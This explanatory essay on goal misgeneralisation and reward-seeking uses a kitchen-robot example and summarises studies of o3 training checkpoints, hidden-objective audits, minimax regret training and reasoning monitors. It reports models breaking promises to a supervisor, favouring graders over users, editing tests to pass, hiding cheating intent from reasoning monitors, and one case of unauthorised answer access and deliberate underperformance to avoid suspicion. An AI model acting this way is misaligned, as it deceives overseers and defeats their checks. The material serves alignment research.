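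A third agent trained where keys were scarce and earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It learned to treat collecting keys as the goal, so when given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

### Habits that look like goals

Shah and colleagues describe cases that a tester could easily miss. In one, an agent collected apples on a grid while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present. When the researchers ran it for 200 steps on the same grid, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples.

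In another case, the researchers showed Gopher, a language model, ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which the model asked the user for each unknown before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask a question before answering, which in the examples looked the same as asking for missing information. A robot that asks the woman sensible questions could have the same fault. Giving it a task for which it already has all the information it needs would test this.

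The tester also has to know what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative, although its trainers wanted it to be both helpful and harmless. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers. In that case, the model would have learned what it was rewarded for, and the fault would lie in the labels. Shah and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

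Researchers designed many of these experiments to produce the failure, so the results don't show how common it is. The failure doesn't seem to be confined to video games, since the robot arms fetched the usual groceries when the instruction named different ones.

### A rival that passes the ordinary tests

A fourth robot, the approval robot, has learned to do whatever it expects to earn a thumbs-up. It fills the lower left shelf during the lessons, then switches to the right-hand shelf after the carpenter's visit because it expects her to approve. Moving the cabinets or changing anything else in the kitchen can't expose it, as long as she sees the result and judges it accurately.

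*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies this problem in language models. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores or monitors the model's work, during training or afterwards. A model can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker. The definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and deceptively aligned models that seek it to avoid retraining.

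The easiest test would be to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one thing and the user another, and see which the model follows. When Højmark and colleagues tried this on models they had instructed to favour one party, the test correctly identified which, but it couldn't show whether reward-seeking had grown during training. Some models recognised the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, reasoned in one transcript that it was being tested and wrote its code the way users preferred. A model that tries to please its actual grader can pass such a test by ignoring the one named in the prompt.

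This difficulty affects safety testing in general. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before the test began. Their method, *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*, works as follows:

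1. The researchers describe a world in which the grader prefers one option and another party, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. They also describe a world with the two preferences swapped.
2. A language model turns each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. These state what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so the model being tested has no behaviour to copy.
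3. The researchers train one copy of the model on the documents from each world, about 9,200 documents per copy.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, with no mention of the preferences in the prompt.

For an option *f*, the measure is

gap = P(*f* | grader prefers *f*, other party doesn't) − P(*f* | other party prefers *f*, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The test needs a second party because a model whose only goal is to serve its users might assume that they share the grader's preferences. In early trials with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

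Most of the experiments used harmless choices in programming, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about two of the models but indicated that the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader before the training.

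### Broken promises during o3's training

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at successive stages of training). The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

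In a higher-stakes test, the documents described agents that could finish a task only by violating a constraint. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to write code with an editing tool, but to get permission to use the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

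| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure, but reasoned that its work was usually graded on passing the tests, and broke the promise. The gap also widened on a second task, in which the model had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

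The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a tester who saw only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its word about nine times in ten.

The gap between the percentages is more reliable than the percentages themselves. In three of the four conditions, the extra training reduced promise-breaking, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent, whichever party they described as valuing it. The gap also doesn't measure honesty, since a model that broke its promise every time, whatever it believed about the grader, would have a gap of zero.

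Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, so they may simply have remembered them better. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap on the coding-style tests still grew. However, this is a weak check, because the filter discarded at least 98.9% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten task sets they had added to the original four.

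Models that exploit flaws in their grading provide another test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and the model had learned to cheat by modifying the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for one style choice on short Python tasks. The same kind of training raised it from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another company's model. The documents hadn't mentioned cheating, so the result suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

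These results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't show how a released model behaves after safety training. The trend over time comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also depends on the model accepting the planted information as true. In about 80,000 responses, the researchers found only one that raised the possibility that the information was false, but their search could detect only doubts that a model had written down. They also had to revise the documents extensively before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the model had not accepted the information.

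### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests can distinguish only between explanations that the tester has thought of. Examining the network may suggest others, but it can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues examined their coin-running agent's critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly change when a coin was present, which fits the agent's behaviour. But the critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of the wall, while the agent went straight through. Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

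Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was influencing what the model did. The probes that found the requested grocery in the robots' networks had not shown whether that information influenced the robots' behaviour.

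In a blind audit, one group plants a hidden objective in a model and other groups try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, after training a model on synthetic documents about what reward models prefer. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors had to uncover 52 hidden biases and that some teams failed after tens of hours of work. In another exercise, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming and on which tests. They classified one of the five correctly.

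Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure how much access to a network's internals helps an investigator find hidden behaviours. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

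With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective added tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0% without using the target's internal activity. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% with some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the target towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

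Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools produced accurate clues when tested separately, but the investigator ignored the clues, couldn't tell them from noise or failed to turn them into the right guess. A better investigator may therefore gain more from internal evidence than this one did.

Kocher and colleagues compare a model before and after training. Their method feeds both versions the same ordinary text and lists the words that the trained version is more likely to produce. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. In a model with planted biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions. It needs only output probabilities, but from both the trained model and a copy from before the training. The list shows what the training emphasised, so a tester can use it to think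 of rival goals, but a behavioural test is needed to find out whether the model pursues any of them.

### Reversing the guidance

The reach robot and the revising robot could still pass all these tests in the same way. The woman could test the goal-learning procedure itself by teaching a robot one thing until its behaviour settles, then giving it opposite guidance and measuring how its behaviour changes.

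The number of reversed lessons the robot needs shows what it assumes about changes in the woman's goal. Suppose it is choosing between "within her reach" and "lower left shelf", and she has pointed to the low shelf on the right ten times. As in the earlier calculation, each gesture multiplies the odds in favour of "within her reach" by *e*², or about 7.4. She then starts pointing to the lower left shelf. If the robot assumes that her goal never changes, it needs ten of these gestures to return to even odds. If it allows a 5% chance of a switch before each gesture, its belief in "within her reach" falls from 0.99 to 0.69 after one gesture and to 0.22 after two. Before the reversal, the robot would have been at least 99% sure under either assumption and would have put the mugs in the same place.

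A robot that obeys whoever spoke last would score highest on a test that measured only how quickly it revises its behavior. The test therefore also needs some guidance that should have no effect, such as a visitor's joke. It should also include objects that the new guidance doesn't mention, such as glasses when the correction was about a mug.

Shah and colleagues report an experiment close to this test. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent could see its reward falling, but it kept following and did far worse than an agent acting at random. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, so this was goal misgeneralisation. The agent had learned to get the order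 from its partner, but not to stop following a partner that led it wrong. The experiment differs from the test proposed here because the partner became unreliable while the goal stayed the same.

The chat model described earlier adapted when a simulated user's taste reversed, but it did so through further training, and the taste concerned only writing style. A new style is easier to learn than a new purpose, because a new purpose should also change how the model handles cases the user hasn't mentioned.

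A system might also respond to reversed guidance by trying to change the teacher's mind. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that has always booked restaurants for a woman named Alice. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call instead. The assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she agrees to the restaurant. If the tester recorded only whether she accepted the booking, this would count as a success. The tester should therefore keep the new guidance fixed whatever the system says, and record any attempt to change the teacher's mind.

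### The tests in the kitchen

The table shows what each robot would do if it worked as described. In every test, the woman should also check that the robot still handles the dishes competently.

| Test | Shelf robot | Reach robot | Revising robot | Approval robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter moves the only low shelf to the right | Keeps filling the lower left shelf | Switches to the right-hand shelf | May use the old shelf once, then follows her correction | Uses the shelf it expects her to approve |
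| She corrects it about one mug, then gives it glasses | Moves mugs at most and leaves the glasses overhead | Puts the glasses low, with or without the correction | Puts the glasses low because of the correction | Puts the glasses where it expects praise |
| One copy learns that a scoring program rewards high shelves and she wants low ones, and another copy learns the reverse | Both copies use the lower left shelf | Both copies use the low shelf | Each copy follows her | Each copy follows the scoring program |
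| An engineer suppresses the network's internal signal for expected approval | No change | No change | Keeps its current view of the goal | Its choice of shelf changes |
| Her shoulder heals and she asks for the mugs by the kettle | Keeps filling the lower left shelf | Can't learn the new preference | Moves the mugs and leaves the low shelf free for pans | Moves the mugs if it expects her to look |
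| A visitor jokes that mugs belong on the floor | No change | No change | No change, if it has learned whose guidance counts | Puts them on the floor if it expects the visitor to rate it |

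## Changing the training so that the intended goal wins

When a robot fails one of these tests, its developers can add the test situation to its training. If they add kitchens where the only low shelf is on the right, the shelf robot loses reward for every mug it puts overhead, and training changes its weights accordingly. In principle, a single kitchen where the two goals require different shelves is enough to make the reward favour one goal over the other.

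How often the network meets such a kitchen matters in practice. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent learned to seek the coin when it was somewhere other than the far wall in 2% of the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of such levels in other games and found that a network can keep the wrong goal even when some of its training contradicts it.

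### Why a rare case can weigh too little

Suppose a company trains robots in 100 simulated kitchens. In 99 of them, the owner can reach only the lower left shelf, and in the last one, the only low shelf is on the right. A robot's score in each kitchen is the share of mugs that end up within the owner's reach.

| Robot | Score in the 99 kitchens | Score in the last kitchen | Average score | Largest regret |
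|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf robot | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Reach robot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reach robot that drops one mug in 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training would produce the reach robot if it maximised the average score perfectly, but it always stops short of that. The shelf robot scores higher on average than the clumsy reach robot, and a network that has become the shelf robot can raise its average score by only 0.01.

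*Regret* is the difference between the best score any policy could get in a situation and the score this policy gets:

G(π; ℓ) = max V(π′; ℓ) − V(π; ℓ)

Here ℓ is a *level*, one version of the environment, such as one kitchen. V is the expected score, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. *Minimax regret* training searches for the policy whose largest regret on any level is smallest. By this measure, the clumsy reach robot is far better than the shelf robot, however rare the last kitchen is.

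Maximising the lowest score would be simpler, but it can fail when some levels are impossible. If one kitchen had no shelf within reach, every robot would score 0 there, so all of them would have the same lowest score. Their regret in that kitchen would also be 0, so training based on regret would still focus on kitchens where a robot could do better.

### What the theorems guarantee

A level is *separating* if a policy that perfectly pursues the rival goal can lose more than some amount *C* on it, measured by the intended goal. Separating levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the levels the system meets in use. On the other levels, perfectly pursuing the rival goal also satisfies the intended one.

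Abdel Sadek and colleagues first prove that training on the average score can fail. Their theorem assumes that scores run from 0 to 1, training stops within ε of the best average, and α is at most ε. Under these assumptions, some policy that training would accept pursues the rival goal perfectly in use, where its average score is more than β · *C* below the best possible. If nine in ten real kitchens are separating and *C* is 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy, but not how likely that is. The likelihood depends on which goals a network learns most easily.

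They then prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores within ε of the best possible in use, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of them.

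Nobody has to know the rival goal in advance, which makes the method attractive, but the guarantee has conditions:

- The training must be able to produce the levels that the system will meet in use.
- The reward must be correct on the separating levels.
- Something has to find the levels with the most regret. If the search is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its error.
- The policy must be able to see everything about the level that matters. Otherwise the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

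The last condition is hard to meet in a home. Suppose two kitchens look identical, but one owner wants her mugs low because of her shoulder and the other wants them by the kettle. A robot that can't tell the owners apart can do no better than choose at random, which gives it an expected regret of 0.5 in each kitchen. It can avoid this regret only by getting more information, for example by asking.

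### Mice, cheese and keys

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no separating levels and with only separating levels. The usual method, *domain randomisation*, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The table shows roughly how many separating levels this method needed before the mouse learned the intended goal.

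| Task | Most training levels | Test levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

They compared this with two methods that look for levels with high regret. Prioritised level replay samples new levels, estimates the mouse's regret on each, and trains the mouse only on a stored set of those with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and estimates the regret on the results. Both methods need the best possible score on a level to estimate regret. The researchers tried both a realistic estimate of that score, which was the best the mouse had achieved on the level, and an exact figure from a program that solved each maze.

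In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were separating, a tenth of the share that domain randomisation needed. ACCEL with exact scores was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. Weaker combinations failed once separating levels became too rare, because the search seldom found one to store. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL sometimes prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no separating levels.

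ACCEL with the realistic estimate failed most clearly in the task with keys and chests, where it did worse than domain randomisation. The mouse rarely earned a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so the program underestimated what was possible there. The same error could happen with the shelf robot. If it has never put a mug within reach in the rebuilt kitchen, its best score and its latest score there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 − 0 = 0. The program would then discard that kitchen, even though the robot needs it for training.

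Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because more capable systems should be better at finding levels with high regret. That would make those levels easier to find, but it wouldn't make the reward on them correct. If developers can't find a separating level before release, they need another approach. The paper mentions work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert, though asking has a downside.

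### Repairing robots that ignore the instruction

The robot arms that picked up the ketchup when asked for the milk had also trained on too few separating cases. Each scene came with only one instruction, so the policy could fit the training data without using the words. Jiang and colleagues list several fixes from 2026. For robot navigation, Glossop and colleagues add *counterfactual* pairs of instruction and action, which show what the robot should have done in the same scene if someone had asked for something else. When the same picture appears with "ketchup" and one movement, and again with "milk" and a different movement, a policy that uses only the picture can't fit the data.

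Developers need to pair the new instruction with new movements. If they changed only the words, they would teach the robot to fetch ketchup when someone asks for milk. Hindsight relabelling alone doesn't solve this, because a robot that always fetches ketchup produces only examples of fetching ketchup. Zhao and colleagues' results with π0.5, described earlier, suggest that the right data helps.

Other repairs use *guidance* in a technical sense of the word, which means strengthening the effect of one input on a network's output. Fang and colleagues apply this to the robot's actions, and Zhan and colleagues combine more varied instructions with guidance against a policy that sees only the scene. For a choice between objects, the general idea is

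π′(*a* | *o*, *g*) ∝ π(*a* | *o*, *g*) · [π(*a* | *o*, *g*) / π(*a* | *o*)]ʷ

where π(*a* | *o*) is the choice the robot would make from the scene alone and *w* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that from the scene alone the robot would pick the ketchup with probability 0.95 and the milk with probability 0.05, and that asking for milk shifts these to 0.80 and 0.20. The request has made the milk four times as likely, but the robot still usually takes the ketchup. With *w* = 1, the chance that it takes the milk rises to 54%, and with *w* = 2 to 85%.

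If the instruction makes no difference to the policy, the ratio is 1 and guidance does nothing. If the instruction shifts the action in an unhelpful direction, guidance amplifies that shift. Jiang and colleagues' measurements don't show whether the shift is helpful. Counterfactual pairs are therefore the more basic fix, because they can teach a policy how the words should affect its movements.

Neither repair teaches the robot why someone gave an instruction. If the woman calls "lower left shelf, as usual" before she has seen the new cabinets, a robot that follows her words exactly will put her mugs on the new lower left shelf, which is above her head. To learn her purpose, it would need training cases where the instruction and the purpose conflict and the reward favours the purpose.

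### A rival that scores well everywhere

Adding more cases doesn't expose the approval robot, because it does whatever it expects to earn a thumbs-up. Højmark and colleagues argue that a language model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets a high reward in every environment, so adding environments gives training no way to penalise it. In one transcript they selected, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

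Minimax regret could make this worse if the grader is wrong. Suppose two robots each break a glass while the woman is out. One hides the pieces and gets a thumbs-up, which scores 1. The other leaves them in view, tells her, and gets a thumbs-down, which scores 0. By her ratings, the honest robot has a regret of 1 and the other has none. A program that searched for high regret would keep choosing kitchens with broken glasses and would train the honest robot to hide the pieces. The proof excludes this case by requiring the reward to be correct on the levels that matter.

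Penalising each lapse that developers notice may also work less well than it appears to, because the model might learn only that this grader objects to this lapse, and behave as before elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Schoen and colleagues that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

### How variety can favour reward-seeking

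More varied training may even favour such a strategy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

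A small example shows why the amount of computing matters. Suppose a company has enough computing for 10,000 training attempts. If it uses them all on one task, the model has 10,000 chances to master that task's tricks, but if it spreads them over 1,000 tasks, the model has only ten chances at each. Even then, all 10,000 attempts could make the model better at working out what the grader checks, if what it learns about one grader helps with the next.

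*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model of a training run. It divides the model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, so the expected reward is

J = *p* · K + (1 − *p*) · L

where *p* is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, K is their average reward, and L is the average reward of the others. Training raises *p* as long as K is greater than L. It also improves L, which can close the gap before *p* has risen far. If reasoning about reward transfers well between tasks and task-specific skill hardly transfers at all, adding tasks speeds up the growth of *p* more than the growth of L. Above some number of tasks, reward-seeking wins. The rarer it is at the start, the more tasks this takes.

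The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. The toy model assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward than the alternative from the start, and it sorts every attempt into one of two kinds. Many useful abilities also transfer between tasks, including arithmetic and perhaps the habit of working out what a user wants. Varied tasks therefore favour general strategies over narrow ones, but whether a good general strategy wins depends on how often each strategy appears at the start, how quickly it improves, and what the graders reward.

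The experimental evidence is mixed too. Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow during o3's training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after similar training. The replication attempt covered only one other model, so it shows that the result may not be general, but it does not identify which feature of o3's training was responsible.

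OpenAI has also found that desirable traits can spread. It used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the model improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging evidence about behaviour, but the model might have become better at guessing what such tests reward instead of acquiring the traits themselves. Repeating the experiment while giving the model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, could help to separate these explanations.

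### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If developers can't remove every flaw from the rewards, they can try to change what the model learns from exploiting them. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out afterwards. If a programming task rewards any solution that passes the tests, they might tell the model that it may edit the tests for this exercise. A model that edits them is then following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat whenever it can.

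One explanation is that the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely, so training has less to change. Suppose a model edits the tests in 5% of attempts without permission and in 60% with it, and training raises the rate to 95% in either case. The logarithm of the probability must rise by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 without permission, but only by ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 with it. The smaller change should have less effect on how the model behaves elsewhere.

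Without the instruction, a model motivated to do what its developers intend scores worse than one motivated by reward, because only the second will cheat. The instruction lets both edit the tests, so they score about the same. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore suggests that inoculation prompting can help aligned motives compete with reward-seeking ones. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a more general theoretical case for influencing which motives a model tries during training, because rewards can reinforce only what the model has tried.

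The method only partly solves the problem. Højmark and colleagues say that it can reduce the gap between what developers intend and what the training rewards, but they cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which it still led to undesirable generalisation. It also gives honest and reward-seeking motives the same score, so the outcome depends on which was stronger to begin with. Developers have to know in advance which behaviour to ask for, whereas with minimax regret they can in principle find the troublesome cases through training. Because the model has still practised the behaviour, a later prompt that resembles the training instruction might bring it back.

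### Penalising the reasoning

Developers can often see a model planning a shortcut in its written reasoning, and they can penalise the plan during training. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), the model kept cheating but hid its intent.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. A model penalised for planning shortcuts in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by leaving the plans out and still taking the shortcuts. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning.

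Written reasoning is an incomplete record even without such a penalty. In tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Still, the reasoning can contain evidence that is missing from the result. The same paper describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader that saw only the solution would have had little reason to penalise it.
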